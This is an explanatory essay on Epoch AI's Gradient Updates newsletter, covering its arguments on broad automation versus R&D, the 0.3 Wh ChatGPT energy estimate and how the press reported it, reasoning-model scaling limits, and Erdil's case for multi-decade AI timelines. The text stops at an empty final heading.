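# Gradient Updates: its influence on AI forecasting and its critics

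## What is Gradient Updates, and what view of AI does it put forward?

Gradient Updates is a newsletter of signed essays about artificial intelligence, published by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that collects data on how fast AI is developing and what drives it. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, the group began in 2021 as volunteers who gathered figures on hundreds of machine learning models, and they founded the organisation after the success of their 2022 paper on trends in training compute, the computing power used to make a model. Epoch now keeps public databases of models, chips and data centres, and tests new models on benchmarks, some of which it writes itself. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, explained in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that the organisation takes no stance on AI policy or on whether advancing AI is good for society. Its staff are free to give their own opinions.

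The first issue of Gradient Updates came out on 6 December 2024. Ege Erdil, then a senior researcher at Epoch AI, led the project and wrote most of the early essays. In *Announcing Gradient Updates*, Erdil (2024) promised to address one question each week instead of rounding up the news. The first issue covered what US export controls had meant for Chinese AI, and the second covered why the leading language models had become much smaller than GPT-4. A notice on the newsletter's web page (Epoch AI, *Gradient Updates*) says that posts reflect their authors' views and not necessarily those of Epoch as a whole. Epoch AI (2026) counted 40 issues in 2025, including guest posts, ten times as many as in 2024.

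Erdil has since left. Of the ten newest issues on the website, Anson Ho co-wrote five and Jean-Stanislas Denain four. Denain leads Epoch's Insights Team (Lambert, 2026, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*).

It is unclear whether the newsletter still exists under its old name. In early December 2026, the website's list ended at 27 August. But *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) appeared under the Gradient Updates label on 9 October on Substack, the platform that emails the essays to subscribers. Owen and Bye describe it as a summary of a longer report, which has the same title (Owen, 2026) and which Epoch files among its reports. Epoch AI's Substack archive has similar pieces from September and early October on the falling price of AI and the number of AI agents, and *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026), a separate roundup, links to full reports on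 both subjects. The likeliest explanation for the gap is therefore that by autumn the essays had become digests of formal research, which the website lists elsewhere. The notice about authors' own views fits such digests less well than it fitted the essays of 2025.

### The outlook of 2025

The 2025 essays gave Epoch a reputation for having a worldview. One sympathetic reader that year called Epoch an intellectual scene, meaning a small circle of thinkers whose ideas support one another and who are confident enough not to mind that most people in the field disagree. The ideas were long AI timelines (forecasts that put very capable AI far off), a slow takeoff (a gradual passage from useful AI to AI that transforms the world), explosive economic growth at the end of that takeoff, and optimism about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. They also included worries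 about over-regulation and about hawkishness toward China, and sympathy for the idea of rights for AI systems. The combination was new, though few of the individual positions were.

The newsletter argued for only some of these ideas. Erdil argued for timelines of several decades in one issue, and he and Matthew Barnett, a colleague at Epoch, argued for slow takeoff and eventual explosive growth in another. Epoch AI reported that GATE, its formal model of how investment in AI feeds back into the economy, can also produce explosive growth. The newsletter did not argue for the ideas about alignment and AI rights. Barnett had written more on the whole set of ideas than anyone else in the circle, but mostly in his own posts. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), which lists the year's most viewed short pieces, includes five issues of the newsletter, none of them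 about alignment or AI rights.

There is also some reason to doubt that Epoch as a whole ever shared this outlook. Epoch AI's director pointed out that one co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, while another, Tamay Besiroglu, left with three other employees to start Mechanize, a company that makes data for automating work. One would not expect people with a single view of AI to leave for such different projects. The word "scene" seems fair for a circle inside Epoch that included Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, but misleading for the whole organisation.

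### The case for broad automation

Erdil and Barnett set out the economic part of this outlook most fully in March 2025, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They disputed the view, which they attributed to the heads of the leading AI companies, that AI will change the economy mainly by doing research and development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had listed five ways AI could benefit people, three of which were research in biology, neuroscience and economics. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had talked of curing all diseases. Sam Altman of OpenAI was more moderate, comparing AI to the transistor, which spread throughout the economy, but he too expected AI's effect on science to surpass its other effects.

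Erdil and Barnett argue that research would not be the most valuable use of an AI that could do all R&D, either before or after it could outperform people at everything. They grant that such an AI, even if used only for R&D, would add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth.

The argument starts from growth accounting, the practice of dividing past growth among its sources. US labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Around half of that came from capital deepening, meaning that each worker had more equipment, buildings and software. Another 0.8 points came from total factor productivity (TFP), the growth in output that remains after economists have accounted for the growth of labour and capital. R&D accounts for part of that 0.8 points. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics credits privately financed R&D with about 0.2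 points a year. For publicly financed R&D, Erdil and Barnett rely on the economists Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens, who in 2023 attributed a quarter of TFP growth to it, or about another 0.2 points.

| Source of growth in US labour productivity | Points per year | Share of 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Private R&D | 0.2 | about 10% |
| Public R&D | 0.2 | about 10% |
| Other TFP growth, such as better management, learning by doing and the spread of know-how | 0.4 | about 20% |
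| Capital deepening | about 0.95 | about 50% |

The rows add up to a little less than 1.9, partly because of rounding and partly because workers became more educated and experienced. Formal research accounts for 0.4 points, roughly a fifth of the total.

Erdil and Barnett check this against what Americans spend. If capital contributes five times as much to growth as private R&D does, and returns diminish equally fast in both, then investment in capital should be about five times as large. Americans do invest about $5 trillion a year in capital, against $1 trillion in R&D. This match is weaker support than it seems, because Erdil and Barnett also hold that companies capture only a small part of the benefit of their own research. Companies that ignore the benefits to others should spend less on research than its contribution to growth would justify. If they are in fact spending in proportion,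 then either those outside benefits are modest or the estimate of 0.2 points is too low. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge a version of this worry and reply that TFP differs between countries and periods for too many other reasons for research to explain most of it.

Erdil and Barnett estimate that AI able to do human work would raise output more if used across the economy than if used only for R&D. They compare elasticities, the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by 1%. The elasticity for labour in the US economy is about 0.6, so doubling effective labour would raise output by about 52%. They put the elasticity for R&D at probably around a fifth of that, or 0.12, so doubling research effort would raise output by about 9%. Even if research causes all growth in total factor productivity, as Nicholas Bloom and colleagues assumed in an influential 2020 paper, the elasticity for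 R&D is near 0.3, and doubling research raises output by 23%. Erdil and Barnett's rule of thumb is to automate whatever the economy now pays most for, and the US pays about twenty times as much for labour in general as for labour in explicit R&D.

The same numbers show why people who expected a slow transition could also expect extraordinary growth. Today an economy can reinvest its output in machines but can't manufacture workers. Once AI can do the work, it can make more of both. Labour and capital together have an elasticity of about one, so doubling both roughly doubles output, and any improvement in productivity that comes along with the larger economy pushes the result above double. The extra output then buys more AI and more machines. Erdil and Barnett think growth could end up ten times faster than today's, or faster still. (The 0.6 itself would shrink if AI labour became abundant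 while factories and power plants did not, so the calculation depends on capital keeping pace.)

AI that improves AI might overturn this view. Erdil and Barnett think a software-only singularity is unlikely. In this scenario, AI keeps improving its own algorithms in a runaway process on a fixed stock of chips, but they expect research to stall without more computing power for experiments.

Their other main argument is about whether AI will automate research first, even if research matters less than other work. It might, if research is mostly reasoning, which recent models are good at. To test this, Erdil and Barnett took the 14 tasks that O\*NET, a US survey of occupations, lists for medical scientists, and asked whether abstract reasoning alone would be enough to do each one. They judged that it would be for six tasks, including writing articles and grant applications, teaching, and advising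 other professionals. The other eight include preparing tissue samples, using electron microscopes and planning studies of disease. Only one of the five most important tasks was among the six. They then had a language model, GPT-4.5, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations in a similar way, with separate categories for work that needs complex computer use and work that needs physical presence. Much of that work also required more than reasoning.

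Erdil and Barnett infer from this that by the time AI can do everything a researcher does, it will already be able to do many jobs that are more routine. They therefore expect waves of automation in ordinary work, spread over several years or even decades, before any explosion in science. They think labour markets and public opinion will have changed a good deal by then, which is why they call the coming takeoff "diffuse and salient".

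The task table is weaker evidence than the growth accounting. The authors say its labels are their own guesses, and several could be reversed. Planning a study of a disease sounds at least as much like reasoning as conferring with a health department, yet planning was labelled "no" and conferring "yes". Medical science is also a favourable example for their argument, because so much of it happens at a laboratory bench.

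### Objections, and Barnett's reply

An obvious objection to the growth accounting is that formal R&D is only part of how people figure things out. A manager might find a better way to organise a warehouse, or a firm might copy a better method from a rival, and neither would show up in an R&D budget. The table above counts these activities under other TFP growth, which is as large as both kinds of research combined. A capable AI would presumably be good at them.

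The accounting also leaves out a compounding effect. Better technology makes machines more profitable, which attracts investment that the table counts as capital deepening. In the standard Solow model of growth, with a labour share of 0.6, each point of TFP growth eventually produces about 1.7 points of growth in labour productivity (one divided by 0.6). By this measure, formal research accounts for around 35% of the total instead of 20%, and TFP as a whole for about 70%. Erdil and Barnett's narrow claim still holds, since formal research explains less than half. But "a fifth" is a low estimate of the growth that would be lost without formal research, and it is not the share of growth that depends on new ideas.

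A deeper problem is that all these figures describe research by humans. People take more than two decades to train and can concentrate for only a few hours a day, and only a limited number are good at science. AI researchers need not share those limits, so the return on adding many of them may be very different from the historical return on adding a few more scientists. This argument seems right, but it is more a reason to doubt the 0.12 than to accept any particular higher number. Projections of AI's effect on ordinary labour rely on the same kind of extrapolation.

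The order of events is open to dispute on separate grounds. Research on AI itself needs no laboratory bench, and there are several reasons to think that companies will automate it early:

- AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them pays even while AI workers are expensive to run.
- An exceptional researcher is worth far more than an average one, which isn't true of most jobs.
- Research tolerates failure. A system with occasional brilliant ideas and many bad ones is useful in a research group and dangerous in an operating theatre.
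- Few regulations require a human to do the work.
- The companies building AI know this job better than any other and own detailed records of how their staff do it.

The newsletter's later authors took the automation of AI research seriously. In June 2026 Denain, Joe Kwon and Ho published Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. This graded scale suits the question better than the yes-or-no approach of 2025, because a tool that does half of a task can speed up research long before it replaces anybody.

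There is now some evidence of such a speed-up. METR, an independent organisation with close ties to the AI industry, estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded that fully self-improving AI might be less than a year away. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, was more sceptical, noting that Anthropic had commissioned the study, had redacted the evidence METR found most useful, and was about to sell shares to the public. Owen and Bye asked AI agents to discover a training technique as good as one recently published by human researchers, which the models had never seen. After thousands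 of dollars' worth of computing, the best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's performance gain.

These findings are compatible, because AI can make human researchers much faster and still be poor at running a project from start to finish. In the 2025 essay, Erdil and Barnett argued that *full* automation of research would come late, and nothing here refutes that. But they also cited the marginal benefits of coding tools up to then as evidence that automating parts of research doesn't accelerate the whole, and if METR is even roughly right, that evidence is out of date. It also isn't obvious that the rest of the economy has been automated first. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, in November 2026 Epoch tried six models, including the two strongest on its index, on real tasks from its office, and none met its standard for employees.

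Two further objections concern whether output is the right measure, rather than the economics itself. The first is that a government that automated research in chip design, cyber operations and weapons might gain more power over its rivals than one that automated its shops and offices, even if the second ended up with the larger economy. Competition between states could then lead them to automate research first. The second is that GDP is a poor measure of welfare, since a cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than it would add to GDP. Amodei and Hassabis were describing how AI might benefit humanity, as Erdil and Barnett's own summary of them shows, and neither was trying to estimate how much growth would come from research and how much from everything else. To that extent, the essay's argument about growth doesn't address their claims.

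Barnett replied to critics by restating his thesis more exactly, as a comparison of two elasticities. He claims that automating R&D alone would raise output by significantly less than automating the rest of labour alone. Technological progress matters no less than other things in his view, but it depends on much more than explicit research: it also takes infrastructure, tools, and all the labour of building an invention and spreading it. He added that he expects AI to match or surpass people in virtually every domain in the long run, so his disagreement with his critics does not come from doubting that AI will become very powerful.

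The restatement is a good answer to the complaint about informal discovery. On Barnett's definition, the manager and the imitating firm count as ordinary labour, so whatever AI adds by doing their work belongs to broad automation. The restatement also refutes the simpler objection that AI research should get the credit for broad automation because automation can't happen without it, since one input can be indispensable to another and still have the smaller elasticity.

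The restatement helps less with the cancer cure. Barnett can fairly say that getting a drug to patients takes factories and nurses as well as scientists, but he still measures output, and the objection was that output leaves out most of what a cure is worth. The restatement has no bearing on early automation of AI research or the advantage to states, because an elasticity measures how much output an input would add, not who will automate what first, or why.

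## Who has used the essays, and did they use them accurately?

Two essays by Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, brought the newsletter into the general press. In one he estimated how much electricity a ChatGPT query uses. In the other he asked how long companies can keep scaling up the training of reasoning models, the language models that learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Journalists mostly reported his main point accurately in the body of their articles, but some of the headlines went further than he had. Officials and forecasters also use Epoch's work, but mostly its data and formal research.

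### How Josh You arrived at 0.3 watt-hours

In early 2025 people often repeated that a ChatGPT query takes about 3 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, ten times as much as a Google search. The 3 Wh came from a 2023 paper by Alex de Vries. In *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, which Epoch AI published in February 2025, Josh You redid the calculation for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general-purpose model, and got about 0.3 Wh. He reasoned as follows:

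1. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's size. Epoch's best guess was 200 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), with a range of 100 to 400 billion. Josh You took the top of the range and assumed that a quarter of the parameters are active at any moment, which gives 100 billion.
2. A model writes in tokens, each about three quarters of a word. One token takes roughly two calculations per active parameter, or 200 billion.
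3. A 500-token answer, around 400 words, therefore takes 100 trillion calculations.
4. An Nvidia H100 chip can do at most 989 trillion calculations a second, so at full speed it would need a tenth of a second. Chips that serve chatbots probably reach only about 10% of full speed, so it needs about one second.
5. With its share of the server and the data centre, an H100 draws up to 1,500 watts, and on average perhaps 70% of that. One second at 1,050 watts is about 0.3 Wh.

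The 10% in the fourth step is a rough guess, and lowering it to 5% would double the energy estimate. Josh You checked it against market prices. Companies that host Llama 3.1 405B, an open model of known size, charged about $3.50 per million tokens on average, while the chips would have cost only 22 cents to rent if they had run at full speed. The ratio is about 6%, but he measured full speed in a lower-precision arithmetic that is twice as fast as the one used in step four. In step four's units, the figure is about 13%, which supports the assumption fairly well.

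Two of the other assumptions push the estimate up. The parameter count is above Epoch's best guess, and the assumed response is longer than the average of about 260 tokens in a large dataset of chatbot conversations. But Josh You said that other assumptions could lower the result to 0.1 Wh or raise it to between 1 and 4 Wh, and the higher range includes the figure he was arguing against.

De Vries had assumed 2,000 tokens of output and 4,000 of input, a model with 175 billion parameters, and older chips running at full power. Josh You thought the token counts were unrealistic for ordinary chats and were the most important difference between the two estimates. The rest of the gap came largely from better hardware and more efficient models, so the new figure partly corrected the old one and partly reflected progress since early 2023.

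The figure was also for short questions. Pasting in 10,000 tokens, about the length of a long magazine article, would use around 2.5 Wh, and 100,000 tokens, or some 200 pages, would use almost 40 Wh. Energy use climbs steeply because a standard language model relates every token of the input to every other. The model uses this energy once per document, not again for each follow-up question, and Josh You noted that OpenAI might have found more efficient methods. Reasoning models also write more. In an informal test on five of his own questions, two reasoning models produced about 2.5 times as many tokens as GPT-4o.

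### What readers made of the estimate

The press reported the 0.3 Wh figure accurately, but often not the conditions attached to it. In Windows Central's *Shockingly, ChatGPT doesn't consume as much power as previously thought*, Kevin Okemwa left out the range for long inputs, though he did mention that image generation was excluded and that reasoning models need more energy. The full headline also attributes "napkin math" to the older estimate. Josh You had told TechCrunch nearly the opposite, that his colleagues' napkin math had made the older estimate look too high.

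PC Gamer's *New research says ChatGPT likely consumes '10 times less' energy* is more careful. Jacob Fox gave the 2.5 to 40 Wh range, explained the changed assumptions and quoted the essay on how uncertain they were. ZME Science also reported the assumptions and both figures for long inputs. But PC Gamer's headline also says that a query uses about the same energy as a Google search. The inference is understandable because Google once put a search at 0.3 Wh, but it published that figure in 2009, and Josh You had warned in a footnote that the figure was very old and that he was not estimating what a search uses today.

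OpenAI also cites the estimate, although Josh You had asked the company to be more transparent so that somebody could produce a better one. *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025), OpenAI's page for teachers and students, contrasts Epoch's "independent analysis" with speculative claims of 3 Wh. It quotes the reassuring sentence about heavy chat users but omits the figures for long inputs. OpenAI last updated the page in June 2026, when GPT-4o was two years old and many people were using AI for longer tasks. The page reports the essay's number accurately, but a teacher could easily take it for a current one. "Independent" also needs some qualification because OpenAI had commissioned mathematics benchmarks from Epoch, although the estimate doesn't rely on private data from the company.

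Researchers used it more rigorously. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025), by engineers at Google, cites the Gradient Updates essay directly and describes its main assumptions correctly. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka et al., 2025), from Microsoft, lists the 0.3 Wh estimate beside others and its own. It says the estimate assumes a model with 200 billion parameters, when Josh You used 100 billion active parameters out of 400 billion, but the error doesn't affect the paper's comparison.

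*The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data and artificial intelligence* (January 2026) refers readers to Epoch for a discussion of the conflicting estimates. It calculates that ChatGPT would need 750 megawatt-hours a day at 0.3 Wh per query, which implies about 2.5 billion daily queries, and concludes that mass adoption makes AI power-hungry even if each query uses little energy. This is compatible with the essay, in which Josh You declined to dismiss worries about AI's total energy use and mentioned projections of around 10% of US electricity by 2030.

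### Was the estimate right?

Other figures soon followed, though they do not all count the same things. Altman wrote in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh (quoted in Willison, 2025). Elsworth and colleagues measured 0.24 Wh for a prompt to Google's Gemini, and Oviedo and colleagues simulated large open models and got 0.31 Wh. In July 2026, Epoch's *What you need to know about AI energy use* gave a higher figure, about 0.6 Wh, from Ostrovsky (2026).

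| Figure | Wh | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Josh You, February 2025 | 0.3 | Estimate for GPT-4o: a short question and a 500-token answer, with server and data-centre overheads, without training |
| Altman, June 2025 | 0.34 | An "average query" to ChatGPT, with no model, method or boundary given |
| Elsworth and colleagues, August 2025 | 0.24 | Measured median text prompt to Gemini: AI chips, ordinary processors, memory, idle machines and cooling, without training or outside networks |
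| Oviedo and colleagues, September 2025 | 0.31 | Simulated median for models above 200 billion parameters and answers of around 300 tokens, with overheads, without training |
| Ostrovsky, July 2026 | 0.6 | A 100-word message to a free chatbot, with a share of the energy spent on developing the model |

Epoch AI wrote at the end of 2025 that Altman had corroborated the estimate. That claim seems too strong. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, pointed out that Altman did not say what an average query is, which model it runs on, or whether the figure includes cooling and training. Elsworth and colleagues consider Altman's figure impossible to compare with other estimates for the same reason.

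Google's measurement is better evidence, even though it concerns a different company's product. Google's figure falls from 0.24 to 0.10 Wh when it counts energy use more narrowly and includes only its most efficient data centres, so the small differences between 0.24, 0.3 and 0.34 Wh don't mean much. All three are far below 3 Wh. Ostrovsky's 0.6 Wh doesn't contradict them, because it includes development, which the earlier estimates leave out.

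The older figure may still have been plausible when de Vries published it. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy for Google's median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, which would put it at about 8 Wh in May 2024. A headline about what people had "previously thought" leaves out how fast the systems were changing, and so suggests that people had simply been wrong.

The missing range for long inputs matters more as people give AI larger tasks. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a query with a typical output of 5,000 tokens, common for reasoning models, uses 3.9 Wh. They calculate that if 10% of one billion daily queries were that long, total consumption would rise from 0.7 to 1.7 gigawatt-hours a day. So 0.3 Wh can be accurate for a typical chat and still be a poor guide to how much electricity AI uses.

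### A limit on compute becomes a forecast of slower progress

In Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, from May 2025, Josh You argued that companies could expand reasoning training very quickly because it was new and still cheap. In this stage, a language model that has already been trained on a vast amount of text is given difficult problems and feedback on its solutions. OpenAI had reported that its o3 model used ten times as much training compute as o1, released four months earlier, and Josh You took this to mean compute for reasoning training.

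He then asked how much further reasoning training could grow at this pace. OpenAI had not given absolute numbers, so he looked at comparable models. Erdil had estimated in an earlier issue that the reasoning stage of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model about as good as o1, took around 6 × 10²³ calculations and cost about $1 million. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took around 10²³. The largest training runs of any kind exceeded 10²⁶, about 170 times DeepSeek-R1's level. At tenfold growth every three to five months, a company would close that gap in roughly seven to eleven months. After that, reasoning training would be about as large as the biggest training runs and could grow only as fast as they do, around fourfold a year.

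This part of the argument is close to arithmetic, since one part of a budget can't outgrow the whole for long. The inference from slower compute growth to slower progress is much less certain, and Josh You wrote only that progress "may slow down" as well. Companies might run out of suitable problems to train on before they run out of compute. But if most of the gains so far came from better data and algorithms, progress could stay fast. He thought o3 was very likely below the ceiling.

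TechRepublic's *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst* (2025) correctly quotes the passage with "may", but its headline uses "will". The headline also applies the one-year timeline to the slowdown, whereas Josh You had said that reasoning training might catch up with the largest training runs within a year and that progress might slow at some point after that. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* separates the two claims, reporting that growth in compute would slow and leaving open how long the gains would last.

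Epoch AI's own summary of the essay, in its review of 2025, is not entirely accurate either. It said that OpenAI and Anthropic had claimed they could not sustain their rate of scaling for more than one or two years. In the essay, Josh You infers that limit himself and presents the companies as optimists who expected to scale up quickly. The review also said that the exceptional growth in capabilities "could soon slow down", which is hedged like the original but has the same emphasis as TechRepublic's coverage.

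So far there is no sign of the slowdown. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the four: Epoch's index of general capability, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, and an index of mathematics. Across these three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration.

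Epoch AI extended the analysis with data up to 1 September 2026. The best score on the general index had risen steadily by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. No model had beaten the record set in June 2026, but a gap between records in early 2025 had been longer.

TechRepublic's headline was therefore wrong, at least for the work these measures cover, mainly mathematics and programming. Josh You's own claim is harder to judge. Neither analysis measures how much compute companies use for reasoning training, so growth in that compute may have fallen to fourfold a year, as he predicted, without visibly affecting capabilities. And if reasoning training caught up with the largest runs only in the first half of 2026, the data cover just a few months in which progress could have slowed.

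### Officials, forecasters and safety writers

In its report on 2025, Epoch AI counted 107 notable mentions in media and reports, twice as many as in 2024. Those mentions are for the whole organisation, not just Gradient Updates. Epoch also counted 10,300 newsletter subscribers, 2.8 times as many as in 2024. The most visited page on its website in 2025 was the front page of its benchmark collection, not an essay.

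The report's ten testimonials are also about Epoch as a whole. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, wrote that AI timelines are a key question for its strategy and that it had often used numbers from Epoch's reports to analyze them. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project said his team had used Epoch's capabilities index to set the rate of software progress in a forthcoming forecasting model. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI said that people in federal policy circles in Washington trust Epoch and don't suspect it of "motivated reasoning".

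Epoch selected these answers from its own survey and printed them in an appeal for $3 million in donations, so we can't infer from them what a typical reader thinks. They are better evidence of what people use. Several of these respondents name a dataset, an index or a statistical method, but none names an issue of Gradient Updates. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, came closest. He credited Epoch's "analysis and commentary" on reasoning models with helping him describe trends accurately in his policy reports.

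Official documents also tend to cite data and formal research rather than newsletter essays. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review written for governments, cites Epoch's benchmark collection and a 2023 paper on improving models without expensive retraining. An October 2025 update to the previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), cites Epoch's database of AI models.

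Epoch also lists mentions by the US Federal Reserve, the International Energy Agency (IEA) and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress whose authors disagree with Erdil about timelines. Epoch doesn't say which of its works they cite, so the list isn't evidence that they used the newsletter. The IEA clearly made its own estimates of energy per query in 2025. Oviedo and colleagues report these as about 1.25 and 2.25 Wh for two open models, and argue that they are too high because they ignore batching, the standard practice of processing many users' requests together.

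Writers on AI safety have drawn on both kinds of work. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) uses Epoch's formal estimate that better algorithms triple the effective compute behind language models each year. It also discusses whether progress will slow once reasoning training catches up with the available compute, which Josh You was writing about that month.

A later critic of reasoning training built directly on a Gradient Updates essay and used it carefully. The critic argued, against Josh You and others, that most of the benefit had come from letting models write more, which makes every use more expensive. The calculation uses two Anthropic models that Anson Ho and his co-author Berg had compared in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, and treats the newer model as the older one plus reasoning training. Ho and Berg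 had warned that this pairing was debatable. The critic repeated the warning and added that if the newer model had other improvements too, the case against reasoning training would be stronger.

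## Does the case for multi-decade timelines hold up?

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, estimated a median of about 20 years until the full automation of remote work, meaning AI can do every job that people can do from a computer at home, with a 30% chance of it happening within 10 years. Most of the public would find this forecast fast, and Erdil mentions that the economist William Nordhaus thought full automation might take more than a century. People in the AI field found the forecast slow, and many of them treated one to ten years as the default and expected anyone who disagreed to explain why.

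Erdil supports multi-decade timelines with two calculations, one from revenue and one from computing power, and gives some reasons to doubt that AI research will suddenly speed everything up.

### Seven doublings of Nvidia's revenue

No benchmark measures how close AI is to replacing remote workers, so Erdil extrapolated an economic trend. He chose Nvidia's revenue because the chipmaker publishes quarterly accounts and sells to large technology companies as well as AI labs.

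Erdil then assumes that full automation arrives when Nvidia's annual revenue reaches $20 trillion, his estimate of the world's annual wages for jobs that can be done from home. Labour receives about 60% of US output, and the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman found in 2020 that such jobs account for 46% of US wages, so they pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces around a quarter of the world's output, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion, which Erdil cut to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer of these jobs.

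Nvidia's revenue was $39.3 billion in the quarter to January 2025, the last before the essay, or about $157 billion a year. That would have to double seven times to reach $20 trillion. Nvidia had been doubling its revenue roughly once a year, and Erdil calculates that it would take 7 to 8 years to get there at a constant growth rate.

He doesn't expect the growth rate to stay constant. Since early 2023 Nvidia had been adding $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter, and linear growth would take centuries to reach the target. He also points to the internet companies of the 1990s, whose combined revenue rose from under $1 billion to $800 billion in a decade and then grew about ten times more slowly. He prefers a path between the extremes, in which the growth rate falls by around 30% with each doubling.

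Erdil says that the exact size of the slowdown affects the date, but that any slowdown leads to multi-decade timelines. The arithmetic doesn't support this. If the first doubling takes a year and growth slows by 10% with each doubling, seven doublings take about 10 years. They take 15 years at 20% and 26 years at 30%. So the conclusion depends heavily on a number that Erdil chose because it seemed plausible to him.

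Erdil's revenue threshold for automating remote work is also debatable. One forecaster redid the calculation with AI companies' revenue, which was then about $20 billion a year and tripling annually. If those companies captured a tenth of the value of automated remote work, they would be earning $2 trillion a year when it arrived, and they would reach that level by late 2029 on this trend. The forecaster gave only about a 30% chance that growth would last that long, so this was not a prediction. But an employer has little reason to replace a worker with a system that costs just as much, and lowering Erdil's threshold tenfold would remove more than three of his seven doublings.

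Nvidia has since provided a test. Xinhua reported in November 2026, in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, that quarterly revenue had reached $115.8 billion. Starting from January 2025, the three paths would have given roughly the following figures for that quarter:

| Path | Revenue in the quarter |
|---|---|
| Straight line, adding $5 billion to each quarter's revenue | $74 billion |
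| Growth slowing by 30% at each doubling | $113 billion |
| Doubling every year | $132 billion |
| Actual | $115.8 billion |

Erdil's preferred path looks remarkably good here, but partly by luck. He expected fast growth first and slower growth later, but Nvidia's revenue grew at an annual pace of about 64% for the first nine months and then doubled in the following year. One strong year is little evidence about the next five doublings. A slowdown may still come, but the evidence for one is weaker than when he wrote. If revenue kept doubling every year, it would pass $20 trillion in early 2032.

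### How many brains' worth of chips?

Erdil's other calculation assumes that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but Erdil thinks this advantage shrinks as tasks become more ordinary. He puts it at about a thousandfold for translation and less than tenfold for the kind of online research that AI agents were then starting to do.

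He explains this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find easy, such as moving about or using common sense, is hardest for machines, because evolution has optimised those abilities for so long. In a podcast, Erdil and Barnett discussed chess as a contrast. Chess programs needed about 100,000 times more computation, counting improvements in software, to get from the level of a club player to that of a world champion. Human brains differ far less than that in size or energy use, so evolution can't have optimised them for chess, and a machine can overtake them easily.

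Erdil estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as many as one H100 chip, which would put all human brains together at around 10²⁵. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, a dollar in 20 years will buy 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Spending $10 trillion a year will then buy 3 × 10³³ operations a year, or about 10²⁶ a second, ten times humanity's total. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, equivalent to four million brains.

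Erdil's calculation favors long timelines in one respect. AI that takes over remote work only has to match the people who do remote work, but Erdil compares it with ten times the world's population. On his own assumptions, there would be enough chips for this some years before 2045, unless the brain is much more efficient than he supposes. In October 2026, Jason Li and Lynette Bye wrote for Epoch AI that the current buildout could support more AI agents than the US has workers. An agent isn't necessarily as good as a worker, but this suggests that ability will matter more than the number of chips.

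Erdil also noted that the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year per H100, close to world output per person, and that this figure had not risen since ChatGPT appeared. He inferred that AI was not yet much more productive than a typical human. This inference is the weakest step in the essay. A critic pointed out that computing power equal to a brain rents for around $2 an hour, or about $17,500 a year. Competition among sellers keeps revenue near that price however useful the chips are, so the $10,000 figure is better evidence about the chip market than about what AI can do.

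The more serious objection is that the model doesn't account for AIs much faster and smarter than any human. Companies can already pay extra to run an AI more than ten times faster. If speed is valuable, they will use a limited number of very fast AIs for chip design or AI research long before they have enough chips to replace every remote worker. By the time AI had automated everything else, it would probably be far beyond human ability.

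One reader defended Erdil by arguing that he doesn't deny the value of speed and only doubts that AIs will be much faster or smarter than people when they first automate remote work. That seems to be the right reading of the essay, but it doesn't answer the objection. Counting human brains helps estimate when AI could replace everyone, but it can't rule out that far fewer AIs will transform one important field first and so speed up the rest.

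### Would AI research run out of experiments?

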